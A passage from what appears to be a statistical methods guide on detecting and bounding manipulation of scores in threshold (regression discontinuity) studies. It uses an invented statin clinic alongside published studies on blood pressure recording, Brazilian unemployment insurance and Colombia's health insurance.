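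A placebo outcome is one that occurs after treatment but that the treatment cannot affect. Statins do not prevent road accidents, so fewer accidents among patients just above the 10% threshold would suggest that more cautious people had got themselves over it. Placebo outcomes can reveal differences in attitude that earlier records do not contain. Flu vaccination also reflects attitudes to health, but it would be a worse choice because a doctor might offer the vaccine at the appointment about statins.

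### Checks that use the recorded inputs

When the clinic calculates the score from recorded inputs, a researcher can check for the manipulation itself as well as its consequences. Some of these checks come from published research, though often on the quality of records, and others are proposals.

| Check | Records needed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Each input among patients for whom it decides the side | All inputs and the formula | Proposal |
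| Last digits of blood pressure | Individual readings, not averages | Published, mainly on recording quality |
| Typed values against device values | Device memory or photographs | Published on typing accuracy; a proposal for threshold studies |
| Repeat measurements by first score | Every reading, in order | Published for blood pressure cut-offs; a proposal for risk scores |
| Score recalculated from raw data | Inputs and the score staff recorded | Published for hospital warning scores |
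| Differences between clinicians | Who entered each value | Published for digit patterns; a proposal at the threshold |
| Before and after the threshold | Records from both periods | Published |

For each patient, the researcher can work out the critical blood pressure, which would bring the score to exactly 10% with the other inputs unchanged. For the man of 60 it is 143 mmHg. For a similar man who scores 9.5% with a reading of 130 it is 134, and for one who scores 10.6% with a reading of 150 it is 145. The researcher then plots how far each recorded reading is from the patient's own critical value. Staff who prefer round numbers will create a pile at 140 whatever the patient's critical value. But if readings are too common at or just above 134 for one patient, 143 for another and 145 for a third, the most likely explanation is that someone used the calculator to find the reading each patient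 needed.

Smoking needs a different version of this comparison, because a false "yes" takes patients far past the threshold. The researcher recalculates every score as though nobody smoked, then compares the share of recorded smokers on either side of 10%. Just below 10%, a "yes" gets the patient a statin, while just above it changes nothing. Real smoking habits should not change abruptly at 10%, so a higher share of recorded smokers just below it suggests false answers. If 200 of 1,000 patients just below are recorded as smokers but only 150 of 1,000 just above are, the difference is 2.9 standard errors.

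New tests for treatment rules with several scores could extend this idea. *Global Testing in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) tests for a jump in density anywhere along the boundary between treated and untreated combinations of scores, and combines the jumps so that opposite ones do not cancel. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) groups observations near the boundary into clusters and checks whether each cluster is split evenly between the two sides, so it can also detect offsetting manipulation. A researcher could treat age, cholesterol and blood pressure as the scores and the combinations that give a 10% risk score as the boundary, though this application is only a proposal.

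If staff copied blood pressures faithfully from a digital device, about 10% would end in zero. In *Terminal Digit Preference and Threshold Avoidance in Digital Blood Pressure Measurements*, von Dadelszen, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) studied readings from 51,875 women, most of them pregnant, in Africa and South Asia. Staff typed in the values by hand, and 14.2% ended in zero. Averaging each visit's readings almost removed the excess of zeros, so a researcher who has only averages could miss it.

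Some of the women were in trials in which health workers had to refer anyone with a systolic pressure of 140 or more. The researchers modelled how many readings fell at each value and tested for a break at 140, both for these women and for women in a study with no such rule. They found signs in both groups that staff avoided or preferred values around the threshold, so the referral rule cannot be the whole explanation. Without the comparison group, it would have looked as if staff were simply avoiding extra work.

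The device can also cause errors in the readings. Diastolic pressure (the lower number) was recorded as 62 in 6.6% of readings, which the researchers attribute to an error in the devices' algorithm.

Automatic monitors reduce these patterns, but staff can still choose which reading to record. *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* (Kottke, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1.5 million readings from 11 US clinics that replaced manual gauges with automated ones. Staff using the manual gauges recorded only even numbers, so 20% of readings should have ended in zero, but 32.8% did. With the automated monitors, 12.4% did, against an expected 10%. Yet readings of 138 were unusually common under the new system, particularly as the last reading of a visit for patients with hypertension. This would be expected if staff repeated measurements until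 a patient's reading was below 140, though the study did not test that explanation.

Many monitors store their readings, so a researcher can compare them with the values typed into the clinic's records. Some mismatches will be honest mistakes. *Automated image transcription for perinatal blood pressure monitoring using mobile health technology* reports that about 97% of typed blood pressures were correct when checked against photographs of the monitor. Mismatches suggest manipulation if they are more common just above the threshold and tend to raise the score.

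Comparing the recorded pressures with the monitor's readings can reveal manipulation that the density test misses. The density test was not significant at the small clinic, but if staff there had typed false pressures for 31 of the 156 patients just above the threshold, and 3% of other entries contained errors, the researcher would find about 35 mismatches above the threshold and 4 below. The comparison cannot detect when a nurse raises the reading by letting the patient's arm hang down, because the record then matches the monitor.

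**Repeat measurements.** The researcher calculates a score from each patient's first reading and plots the share of patients whom staff measured again at each score. If staff re-measured 200 of the 1,000 patients just below the 10% threshold and only 20 of the 1,000 just above it, they were probably using the threshold to decide whom to re-measure.

Ordinary repeat readings can complicate this comparison because they can change a patient's classification without any manipulation. *Current practice of usual clinic blood pressure measurement* found that UK primary care staff are more likely to take a second reading when the first is high, as guidelines recommend. *Within‐Visit Blood Pressure Variability and Protocol‐Dependent Hypertension Screening Classification* found that more than one in five people with a raised first reading in a Bangladeshi survey averaged below 140/90 on the next two.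 Most of their first readings were close to that threshold. The researcher should therefore check whether repeat readings become suddenly more common at a risk score of 10%, after allowing for the patient's first blood pressure. This check is impossible if the clinic saves only the final reading.

Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, recalculated the scores that nurses on an Oxford surgical ward had worked out by hand from patients' vital signs. They found errors in 16.9% of 13,079 complete sets of observations. The nurse's total was below the alert level in 298 of the 994 sets that should have triggered an alert.

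The errors were not random. After a mistaken alert, 14.7% of patients had a genuine alert at the next observation, compared with 4.2% after a correct score with no alert. After a missed alert, 73.2% had no alert at the next observation, compared with 45.8% after a correct alert. Clifton and colleagues conclude that nurses noticed changes that the score did not capture. If so, a study that used the recorded totals would have different kinds of patients on each side of the threshold, even though nobody meant to deceive. However, these comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear, because mistakes are more likely to cross the threshold when the true score is close to it. Correct alerts would include sicker patients, who are less likely to recover by the next observation. A fairer comparison would match patients on their correct score.

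**Differences between clinicians.** Measurement habits vary between clinicians. *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* reports differences between hospitals, specialties and times of day. In the German transplant inspections, systematic manipulation was concentrated in a minority of programmes, so a researcher should also count patients on each side separately for each clinician. If 30 of a clinician's 40 patients near the threshold are just above it, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is about 0.2%. But in a clinic with 50 such clinicians, at least one would have a split that uneven about 10% of the time, so it is only a reason to examine that clinician's records.

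A researcher can repeat any of these checks on records from before the threshold existed. Cattaneo and colleagues did this for the outcome in a study of Taiwanese children, who pay more for medical care from their third birthday. Visits fell by 1.36 per 10,000 at that age. In an earlier period, when the price did not change at that age, the difference was less than a tenth as large.

The comparison works only if the equipment stays the same. When the 11 US clinics changed monitors, average systolic pressure immediately rose by 5 mmHg. That increase would raise the 60-year-old man's risk score from 9.2% to 9.8%. If a clinic adopted new monitors and a new treatment threshold in the same month, a researcher could easily mistake the effect of the monitors for a response to the threshold.

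### The problem of many tests

If a researcher runs dozens of these tests, some are likely to fail by chance. *Joint diagnostic test of regression discontinuity designs* (Fusejima, Ishihara and Sawada, 2023) reviewed 60 studies from five leading economics journals. The median study ran 12 density and balance tests, and 35% of studies had at least one significant result. Only 4.6% of the individual tests were significant, about what chance would produce if every study were valid. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 46% of the time. Studies with serious failures may never have reached these journals, so the figures do not show that threshold studies are generally valid.

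Fusejima and colleagues propose a joint test of the hypothesis that neither the density nor any covariate jumps at the cutoff. The researcher divides each estimated jump by its standard error. The Max test then uses the largest of these ratios, while the standardised Wald test uses the sum of their squares. The researcher simulates how large each result would be by chance, allowing for correlations between the covariates.

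If the clinic's researcher tests the density and five unrelated covariates, the 5% critical values are about 2.63 for the largest absolute z-statistic and 12.6 for the sum of the squared z-statistics.

| Six results, in standard errors | Largest | Sum of squares | Which test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 2.9, five of 0.5 | 2.9 | 9.7 | Max |
| Six of 1.6 | 1.6 | 15.4 | Standardised Wald |

Fusejima and colleagues recommend the Max test when a researcher suspects imbalance in only a few covariates, and the standardised Wald test otherwise. The researcher has to choose beforehand, since running both and reporting the more convenient one would bring back the multiple testing problem.

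They also advise against testing more than ten covariates together in a moderate-sized sample. In simulations with 1,000 people, ten unrelated covariates and no manipulation, separate tests raised at least one false alarm 42.5% of the time. The two joint tests did so 6.0% and 4.1% of the time. With 25 covariates and 500 people, the Max test's error rate reached 11.6%. The ordinary Wald test, which many statisticians would try first, rejected almost 90% of these valid studies.

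### How much weight balance tests deserve

Ishihara and Sawada argue that balance tests deserve less weight than the density test. If precise manipulation only ever moves patients into treatment, a continuous density is enough to show that the study is valid, and it also implies that the covariates are balanced. Balanced covariates are not enough to show validity, because patients may still differ in ways nobody recorded. Ishihara and Sawada therefore advise against running many balance tests. In a joint test with ten covariates, the density is only one of eleven components, which is another reason to choose a short list of covariates.

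Rosenman and Rajkumar (2019), in *Optimized Partial Identification Bounds for Regression Discontinuity Designs with Manipulation*, also put the density test first and suggest using balance tests as confirmation after it has found a jump.

This ordering suits an expensive drug that everyone wants, but it is risky for statins. In the earlier example, doctors move 100 sick patients above the threshold and 100 pill-averse patients below it. Suppose 60% of the sick patients and 10% of the pill-averse ones have a family history of heart disease, compared with 20% of patients generally. There are still 1,000 patients on each side, so the density test detects no manipulation. But the share with a family history is now 15% below the threshold and 25% above, a difference of 5.6 standard errors. When people have reasons to move scores in both directions, one well-chosen covariate can be more useful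 than the density test.

### An order of work

The following order keeps the researcher from choosing checks to suit the result.

1. Before seeing any outcomes, list the inputs people could change and the directions in which they might want to change them. Choose up to ten covariates, a joint test, and the largest jump that would be tolerable.
2. Recalculate every score from the raw data and investigate any disagreements.
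3. Plot the scores and estimate the jump in density, with its interval.
4. Run the joint test, then report the jump in each covariate with its interval.
5. Examine the one or two inputs that could most easily move patients across the threshold. If possible, compare a sample of entries from each side with the device's memory.
6. Run the placebo tests and compare the periods before and after the threshold.
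7. Analyse the outcome, and report every check whether or not it was reassuring.

These tests will often give conflicting results. A jump in the density of scores at the cutoff with balanced covariates may have a harmless cause, such as staff forgetting to file some low scores. Unbalanced covariates with a smooth density suggest that scores were moved across the cutoff in both directions, or that the imbalance arose by chance. If the density is smooth and the covariates are balanced, but readings cluster at the values patients need to qualify for treatment, manipulation has probably occurred. The density and covariate tests may have been too weak to detect it, or the covariates may have been poorly chosen.

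*Assessing compliance with national guidelines in diabetes care* (Brennan, Kileel and colleagues, 2024) has a mild conflict of this kind. It used South African laboratory records to study whether a result above the diagnostic threshold led to more follow-up tests. Density tests found no jump in either age group, and seven of eight balance tests were not significant. The eighth found that, among patients under 30, 84.9% of those just below the threshold had their first test in a hospital, compared with 82.4% of those just above (p = 0.011). At least one p-value that low would occur by chance in about 5% of studies that ran five tests, as this one did on the younger group, and in about 10% of studies that ran ten, the total for both groups. If follow-up differed by 20 points between hospitals and clinics, the imbalance would shift the estimate by half a point. That is tolerable but worth reporting,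 since the main estimate, for patients aged 30 and over, was only −2.2 points.

An example about students on academic probation, in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, is more worrying. The density test gave a p-value of 0.082, which passes at the usual 5% level. But there were 208 students at one of the two scores nearest the threshold and 67 at the other, and one of five covariates, the students' first-year credits, had a p-value of 0.001. If the density test and the five covariate tests were independent, a p-value that low would appear in only about 0.6% of valid studies. The uneven counts and the credits result both suggest a problem, so a researcher should treat this as a likely failure even though the density test passed.

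A failure does not prove manipulation either. Cattaneo and colleagues describe a study of chemotherapy for breast cancer based on a genetic score from 0 to 100, with a treatment threshold of 26. Tumour size differed significantly even between patients who scored 25 and 26. This difference could arise without anyone manipulating the score, because patients one point apart may differ anyway. The comparison was still unreliable, and reaching 26 barely changed who received chemotherapy, so Cattaneo and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support a threshold analysis.

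## Estimating the effect when manipulation cannot be ruled out

Many researchers abandon a threshold study if the density test finds a jump in the number of patients at the threshold, and otherwise analyse the data as though nobody had manipulated a score. Gerard and colleagues object to both practices, because a real jump may be too small to matter, and the test can miss a jump in a small sample.

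The small clinic passed the density test, although about a fifth of its patients just above 10% have manipulated scores. A database with 1,000,000 patients just below the threshold and 1,003,000 just above would fail the test, although only 0.3% of those above have manipulated scores. If the plain estimate from that database is −2 percentage points, the method described next bounds the true effect between −2.3 and −2.0. That range is narrow enough to make the study worth keeping despite the failed test.

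A better approach is to estimate how many manipulated patients there could be, and then report every effect consistent with that number.

### Trimming bounds

Gerard and colleagues do this using the two groups introduced earlier: the potentially-assigned, who could score on either side of the threshold, and the always-assigned, who always score above it. In the large clinic, with 1,000 patients below the threshold and 1,250 above, the ratio of the densities implies that 20% of those above are always-assigned.

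Everyone just below the cutoff is potentially-assigned, so their event rate of 10% is that group's untreated risk. The researcher cannot tell from the records which 250 of the 1,250 patients just above the cutoff are always-assigned, and so tries the two extreme possibilities.

Suppose that 7% of the patients just above the cutoff have an event, which is 87.5 of the 1,250 on average. At one extreme, all these events happen to always-assigned patients, so the statin lowers the potentially-assigned patients' risk from 10% to 0%, an effect of −10 percentage points. At the other extreme, all the events happen to the 1,000 potentially-assigned patients, so their risk with the statin is 8.75% and the effect is −1.25 points. The true effect lies between −10 and −1.25 points.

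In general, if $p$ is the event rate just above the threshold, $m$ the manipulated share and $\mu_0$ the event rate just below,

$$\max\left(0,\frac{p-m}{1-m}\right)-\mu_0\;\le\;\text{effect}\;\le\;\min\left(1,\frac{p}{1-m}\right)-\mu_0.$$

For an outcome with many possible values, such as days in hospital, the researcher removes the highest 20% of values among patients above the threshold and averages the rest. The researcher then puts those values back, removes the lowest 20%, and averages again. The results are called trimming bounds. Both extremes fit the data equally well, so the researcher cannot narrow the range without more information.

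The table gives the bounds for three of the clinic's earlier cases, which differ only in the kind of patient whose scores staff raised. The true effect is −2 points in all three cases.

| Untreated risk of the 250 | Event rate just above | Plain estimate | Trimming bounds | Manipulated share at which the benefit becomes uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | −3 | −10 to −1.25 | 30% |
| 10% | 8% | −2 | −10 to 0 | 20% |
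| 15% | 9% | −1 | −10 to +1.25 | 10% |

In the last row, the data no longer show whether the statin helps or harms. The lower bound of −10 is of little use in any row, because it means the drug prevents every event. In the first row, this would require 35% of the manipulated patients to have an event while taking a statin, and nobody else to have one. Heart attacks are rare enough that a fifth of the patients could in principle account for all of them.

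The other end shows whether the drug works at all, and a researcher can check it by counting events. In the first row there are about 88 events just above the threshold and 100 just below, so the statin must have prevented some, even though there are more patients above. In the last row there are about 113 events above, and the counts no longer establish the sign of the effect. Manipulation to obtain treatment can only add patients above the threshold or remove them from below, so it can only add events above and remove them from below. This check is valid only if the bands have equal width and the density is nearly flat near the threshold.

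The table's last column is a version of what Gerard and colleagues call the breakdown point. They recommend this calculation for every threshold study, even those where nobody expects manipulation. The researcher assumes a manipulated share of 0%, 1%, 2%, and so on, and reports the share at which the confidence interval first includes an effect of zero. Readers can then judge whether that much manipulation is plausible.

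### What the bounds assume

As in an ordinary threshold study, the outcomes and number of potentially-assigned patients must change smoothly with the score. The always-assigned patients must never have a score below the threshold, which means precise manipulation works in one direction only.

If this second condition fails, the bounds can mislead without warning. When doctors moved 100 sick patients up across the threshold and 100 pill-averse patients down, the density did not jump, so the estimated manipulated share was zero. Both bounds then equaled the plain estimate of zero, although the true effect was −2.

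The method does not require a latent score for every patient, which is an advantage where the score without manipulation is hard to define.

### Unemployment insurance in Brazil

Gerard and colleagues applied their method to unemployment insurance in Brazil. A worker who loses a formal job there can claim benefits only if at least 16 months have passed since the last layoff that led to a claim. The score is the number of days between the new layoff and the date the worker becomes eligible. Workers nearly eligible may persuade their employer to delay the layoff, and others may provoke a layoff once they qualify.

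It is reasonable to assume here that manipulation goes in only one direction. Workers have no reason to avoid eligibility, since they can always choose not to claim, and a Brazilian employer's costs do not rise when its former workers claim. The researchers left out workers whose previous layoff came after the 28th of a month, because February is short and layoffs on the last days of a month therefore bunch at the 16-month mark even without manipulation.

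The sample contained 169,575 workers, of whom 102,791 were within 30 days of the threshold. The density of workers was higher just above the threshold, which implied a manipulated share of 6.4% (95% interval 3.8% to 8.9%). Crossing the threshold raised the proportion who drew benefits by about 71 percentage points. The outcome was the number of days without a formal job, capped at two years.

| Effect of eligibility on days without a formal job | Estimate assuming no manipulation | Trimming bounds |
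|---|---|---|
| Average, counting up to 6 months | 29.4 | 26.4 to 38.7 |
| Average, counting up to 24 months | 61.9 | 31.4 to 80.9 |
| Median, counting up to 24 months | 86 | 75 to 98 |

Eligibility therefore lengthened the time without a formal job by at least a month on average. With sampling error included, the interval for the 24-month average runs from 18.9 to 89.6 days. The finding that benefits delay formal work still holds, but the length of the delay is much less certain than it appears from the standard interval of 55.7 to 68.1 days, which assumes no manipulation.

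A manipulated share of only 6.4% has this much influence because the outcome has a long upper tail. About 15% of the workers still had no formal job after two years, so trimming the longest spells removes only workers at the maximum of about 730 days. This lowers an average of roughly 280 days by about 30. The median hardly depends on the longest spells, so its bounds are tighter. A researcher studying hospital costs, which also have a long upper tail, might choose the median for the same reason.

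Olma (2021), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Truncated Conditional Expectation Functions*, offers a simpler way to calculate the bounds when everyone follows the treatment rule. This method gave the same range on the Brazilian data, 31.4 to 80.9 days, and almost the same confidence interval.

### When some patients depart from the rule

Overrides make the bounds harder to calculate, because a manipulated patient may or may not take the treatment. In the earlier clinic with both overrides and manipulation, where the plain estimate was −3.8 points, the records contain four groups:

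| Group | Patients | Events | Who may be in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above, on a statin | 950 | 63.5 | Compliers, patients who take a statin on either side, always-assigned patients |
| Below, on a statin | 200 | 16 | Patients who take a statin on either side |
| Above, no statin | 300 | 30 | Patients who refuse on either side, always-assigned patients |
| Below, no statin | 800 | 80 | Compliers, patients who refuse on either side |

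Suppose first that every always-assigned patient takes the statin, as people who make an effort to qualify probably would. The 300 untreated patients above the threshold are then all refusers, and the 800 below must include 300 similar refusers, with about 30 events. That leaves 500 compliers below with 50 events, a risk of 10%. Above the threshold, 200 of the treated patients would have taken a statin anyway and had about 16 events. The remaining 750 treated patients are 500 compliers and 250 always-assigned, with 47.5 events. The compliers' risk with the statin is therefore between 0% and 9.5%, and the effect on them is between −10 and −0.5 percentage points.

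Without that assumption, some of the 300 untreated patients above could also be always-assigned, and the data do not show how many. The method tries every possible number and keeps the most extreme results, which widens the range to about −15 to −0.3 points. Both ranges include the plain estimate of −3.8, but they also include effects too small to justify the drug.

### Using what is known about the manipulated patients

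The researcher can learn what the always-assigned patients are like as a group without knowing who they are. In an earlier example, 20% of patients just below the threshold and 28% of those just above had a family history of heart disease. If a fifth of those just above are always-assigned, and the others resemble the patients below, then the share of always-assigned patients with a family history is $(28-0.8\times20)/0.2$, or 60%. This suggests why staff raised their scores, and knowing it may help the clinic prevent manipulation.

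Covariates can also narrow the bounds. Suppose that half of the patients just below the threshold own a blood pressure monitor, and that there are 500 patients without one on each side. All 250 extra patients then own monitors. If risk does not otherwise depend on having a monitor, 40 of the 500 patients without one above the threshold have an event, and the researcher no longer has to allow for manipulation among them. The range in the first row of the clinic's table narrows from [−10, −1.25] to [−6, −1.25]. The plain estimate for patients without monitors, −2, is correct and useful on its own, although it applies only to them.

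A clinician may also be able to rule out the most extreme possibilities. If the manipulated patients' event rate on a statin is between 2% and 15%, the range in the first row becomes −5 to −1.75 points and the range in the last row becomes −2.5 to +0.75. Dorn and Yap describe manipulation with an odds ratio, which is a more formal way to express such a limit. The limit has to come from evidence outside the comparison, such as the patients' earlier records, and readers should see the result with and without it.

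### Patients missing from just below the threshold

Trimming bounds are based on the assumption that the whole difference between 1,000 and 1,250 patients comes from people who arrived above the threshold. The same counts could arise if 250 patients left the group below, for instance if staff re-measured them and their new scores were far from 10%. This is the precise decision that Ishihara and Sawada identified.

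In that case, the 1,250 patients above are a fair sample, with an event rate of 7%. The group below should also contain 1,250 patients, but 250 are missing, and their untreated outcomes are unknown. If none of the 250 would have had an event, the untreated risk is 100 in 1,250, or 8%. If all of them would have, it is 350 in 1,250, or 28%. The effect is therefore between −21 and −1.0 percentage points. The trimming bounds of −10 to −1.25 exclude an effect of −1.0, so they can miss the true effect when patients leave the lower side.

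A researcher often doesn't know how much of the difference comes from arrivals and how much from departures. Ishihara and Sawada give bounds that cover any mixture of the two, provided that precise manipulation only ever favours treatment. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the density below to the density above, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ the average outcomes just above and just below. If the outcome cannot be lower than 0, the upper limit for the effect is the larger of

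$$\mu_+-\rho\,\mu_-\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\mu_+}{\rho}-\mu_-.$$

The lower limit has the same form, but uses the highest possible outcome instead of the lowest. For the clinic with 7% of events above, the range is about −26 to −1.0 points. The formula does not always give the tightest possible range, as its authors acknowledge. The estimated effect stays negative because the count of events above and below allows for patients leaving as well as arriving. These wider bounds, which include trimming bounds as a special case, are safer wherever staff re-measure patients who just miss the threshold, or where patients who miss it tend to disappear from the records.

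The result depends heavily on $\rho$ in their Romanian school data. In the most selective schools, where $\rho$ was 0.987, getting into the better school appeared to raise the share of students whose final exam grade was above the national median by 1.4 percentage points, with bounds of 0.5 to 2.8. In towns with only two schools, where $\rho$ was 0.691, the estimate was 8.2 points, but the bounds ran from −21.2 to 23.4.

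### Scores with few possible values

When a score takes only whole numbers, the densities just above and just below the threshold are hard to define. The method of Rosenman and Rajkumar replaces them with an estimate of how many patients would have had each score without manipulation. It has three steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve with a single peak to the patient counts, allowing for missing patients in a region below the threshold and extra patients in a region above it.
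2. At each score, take the smaller of the actual count and the fitted count as the number of patients whose scores nobody changed.
3. At scores with more patients than that, choose which ones to leave out so that the estimated effect is as large as possible. Then choose again to make it as small as possible.

In the whole-percentage example with 620 patients at 10%, a fitted count of 540 would mean leaving out 80.

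The method assumes that no score both loses and gains manipulated patients, and that the unmanipulated counts follow the assumed shape. If the curve fits badly, the method will remove the wrong number of patients.

In a simulation of 5,000 people, the treatment had no effect, and between 10% and 30% of the people at each of the three scores below the threshold raised their scores. The plain regression discontinuity estimate was −0.98, with an interval from −1.42 to −0.55, so a researcher would have reported an effect that did not exist. The bounds ran from −2.70 to 0.70, which includes the true value of zero. Even a covariate with a correlation of 0.8 with the score narrowed the bounds only slightly, to −2.47 and 0.60.

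The computer search in the third step does not always find the most extreme choice of patients. If it stops early, the reported range is too narrow. A range that includes zero is therefore more trustworthy than one that barely excludes it.

### Leaving out the patients nearest the threshold

Instead of allowing for patients with manipulated scores, a researcher can exclude everyone in the range of scores where manipulation is likely, using the "donut" approach that Barreca and colleagues applied to birth weights. The researcher then fits a line to the remaining patients on each side of the cutoff and extends both lines to it.

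Suppose the clinic's staff raise only scores between 9.2% and 10%, and always to just above 10%. A researcher who leaves out everyone from 9% to 11% removes all of these patients and the gap they left. If risk rises in a straight line with the score, the lines fitted to the remaining patients reach the threshold at 10% from below and 8% from above, and the estimated effect is the correct −2 points.

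Excluding patients whose scores fall in a gap around the cutoff works only if manipulation stays inside that gap. *Donut Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Noack and Rothe, 2023) formally requires that patients whose latent (unmanipulated) scores are outside the gap keep those scores, and that patients whose latent scores are inside it have recorded scores inside it too. Raising a blood pressure reading by a few points can satisfy this condition, but a false entry for smoking does not, because it changes the risk score too much.

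The lines must also be nearly straight, since the gap contains no data to correct them. Suppose the slope of risk against the score could change by up to 0.2 for each percentage point of score. With a gap of 1 point on each side, the estimated effect could be off by up to 0.2 points in either direction, however many patients there are. With a gap of 2 points on each side, it could be off by up to 0.8, because the error grows with the square of the distance.

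The patients nearest the threshold are also the most informative. Noack and Rothe calculate that leaving out the nearest 10% of the bandwidth increases the bias from curvature by 41% to 63% and the variance by 53% to 61%. Leaving out the outermost 10% instead would reduce the bias by 19% and increase the variance by about 11%. The gap around the threshold makes confidence intervals that allow for the worst possible bias 26% to 33% longer, and the common intervals that subtract an estimate of the bias 60% to 66% longer. The common intervals are reliable only when the gap is small compared with the bandwidth.

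A large gap at the cutoff can make the estimate almost uninformative. Noack and Rothe re-analysed a study of teachers in Pakistan that left out four years of unusually low hiring before a change in contracts. The gap was half as wide as the band of years used for the estimate. Leaving those years out raised the estimated jump in temporary contracts from 14 to 94 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −11 to 199.

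Gerard and colleagues' more basic objection is that the extended lines describe the patients who would be at the threshold if the cause of manipulation disappeared, a population that may never exist. Extending the lines also gives up the main attraction of a threshold study, which is comparing people who are actually close to the threshold, whereas trimming bounds apply to patients who are there now.

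The objection is strongest when manipulation is part of people's ordinary behavior, as when workers and employers time layoffs around a benefit rule. It is weaker at the clinic, where the score without manipulation is the one an honest blood pressure reading would give. The practical part of the objection still applies there, because the result depends on lines drawn through a region with no data.

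Noack and Rothe, the latter a co-author of that objection, suggest another use for the donut. Researchers can treat a large difference between the donut estimate and the ordinary estimate as a sign of a problem, even if they trust neither estimate. Comparing the two confidence intervals would be wrong because the estimates use mostly the same patients and are therefore correlated. The paper provides a test that accounts for this correlation.

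They applied it to the dispute about babies at 1,500 grams. Leaving out only the babies recorded at exactly 1,500 grams reduced the estimated benefit of extra care from 0.95 to 0.54 percentage points, and the test gave a p-value of 0.10. Leaving out all babies within 3 grams of 1,500, which also removes the pile at 53 ounces, reduced the estimate to 0.16, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.80, and the test gave a p-value of 0.001. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in the estimate, but the interval still includes a benefit of half a percentage point.

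*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* recommends leaving out the patients closest to the threshold even when nobody suspects manipulation, because those few patients have the most influence on the fitted lines. The size of the gap is harder to choose. Noack and Rothe think the data alone cannot determine it if the aim is a valid estimate of the effect. At the clinic, knowledge about the inputs to the risk score can help. Seven points of blood pressure add about 0.8 points to the score, so a gap narrower than that would keep some of the range below the threshold where manipulated patients are missing.

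### Rebuilding the score from other records

A better option is to recalculate the score from inputs that nobody had a reason to change, if the researcher can find them. *Risk Protection, Service Use, and Health Outcomes under Colombia's Health Insurance Program* (Miller, Pinto and Vera-Hernández, 2013) does this for a public insurance scheme for the poor. Colombia decided eligibility with Sisben, an index of living standards from 0 to 100 based on 14 items such as housing materials, possessions and education. Households in towns qualified if they scored below 48, and both households and local officials had been manipulating the scores.

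The researchers replaced the official scores with their own. They applied the official formula to the same items from independent household surveys, whose interviewers had no stake in who was insured. Many counties could not afford to insure everyone who qualified, so they used lower, unpublished thresholds. The researchers therefore estimated a threshold for each county, compared people on either side of it, and divided the jump in each outcome by the jump in enrolment. The recalculated score acted as an instrument, a variable that changes the chance of treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

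Enrolment made households' spending on hospital stays less variable, so the scheme protected them from some of the cost of sudden illness. Use of preventive services rose sharply, nearly doubling for some services. *Impact of community-based health insurance on utilisation of preventive health services* cites a rise of 29 percentage points in preventive visits to a doctor. Health improved in ways that preventive care could explain, but the evidence on treatment for existing illness was mixed.

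Miller and colleagues note that their samples were fairly small, that the surveys took place after the official scoring, and that the county thresholds were estimates. They expected these weaknesses mainly to hide effects, not create them. Surveying after enrolment could also be a problem if insurance changed the items in the index, for example by letting families buy more possessions, but they found little sign of such changes.

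The clinic could similarly rebuild its scores from the first reading in the blood pressure monitor's memory, the laboratory's cholesterol result and the pharmacy's records. Suppose staff type in higher pressures for 200 patients who score just below 10% and whose untreated risk is 15%, and all of them get a statin. The recorded scores gave an estimate of +0.08 points. The rebuilt scores put these patients back below the threshold, so they count as overrides. The proportion treated jumps by 80 points at the threshold, and the ordinary method for fuzzy designs gives −2 points, as it did when doctors prescribed the statin without changing any scores.

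The rebuilt score must exactly match the unmanipulated score for a good share of patients. Last year's blood pressure, for example, typically differs from this year's by several points. If a researcher used it to rebuild the score, patients with a rebuilt score of 9.9% would be almost as likely to have qualified as those with 10.1%, and there would be no jump in treatment to divide by. If the rebuilt score is exact for 60% of patients and slightly wrong for the rest, the jump in treatment falls from 80 to about 48 percentage points. The jump in outcomes shrinks in proportion, so the estimate is still −2, but the study needs nearly three times as many patients for the same precision.

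Rebuilding the risk score from another record does not help if that record contains the same manipulation. For example, if a nurse lets the patient's arm hang down during a blood pressure measurement, the monitor's memory also holds the inflated reading.

### What to report

A researcher should choose among these methods before seeing the outcomes, because each relies on different facts about who could change a score. The researcher should always report the plain estimate too, and state clearly that it assumes no harmful manipulation.

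| Evidence | Main result | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Any jump in density is demonstrably small, covariates are balanced, and people would only want to move scores towards treatment | Plain estimate | Breakdown point, and bounds at the largest manipulated share that the data allow |
| No significant jump, but too few patients to exclude a large one | Bounds at the largest share that the data allow | Plain estimate and breakdown point |
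| Clear jump, and manipulation only towards treatment | Trimming bounds, or the wider bounds if staff re-measure patients or outcomes are missing | Characteristics of the manipulated patients |
| Problems confined to scores very close to the threshold, such as rounding | Donut estimate, with the gap chosen from knowledge of the inputs | Results for several other gaps, and the test against the plain estimate |
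| Reliable inputs available from another source | Fuzzy estimate from the rebuilt score | Size of the jump in treatment at the threshold |
| Signs that people moved scores in both directions, and no other source of inputs | No estimate of the effect | The checks that failed |

The first three rows depend on the interval for the manipulated share as well as its estimate. Suppose 7% of patients have an event just above the threshold and 10% just below, so that the breakdown point is 30%. In the large clinic, the 90% interval for the density ratio ends at 1.34, which means a manipulated share of at most 25%. This is below the breakdown point, so the statin still shows a benefit, before allowing for sampling error in the event rates. In the small clinic, the interval ends at 1.52, or a share of 34%, which is above the breakdown point, so the benefit is in doubt. The evidence that the statin works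 is therefore stronger in the large clinic, even though it failed the density test and the small clinic passed.

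## Designing a threshold rule whose effect can be measured

A health system that has not yet introduced its threshold rule can prevent much of the manipulation that researchers would otherwise have to account for. Suppose the invented clinic plans to start offering statins next year to patients with a predicted risk of at least 10%. It can still decide where the inputs come from, how doctors may disagree with a score, what staff know about the threshold, and whether chance plays any part in who gets treatment.

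### Inputs, first scores and records

The clinic should take as many inputs as it can from sources that nobody in the consulting room controls. Blood pressure monitors can send readings straight to the record, the laboratory can supply cholesterol results, and the pharmacy can show who takes blood pressure drugs. This costs money and only prevents staff from typing in false values. A nurse can still raise a blood pressure reading by letting the patient's arm hang.

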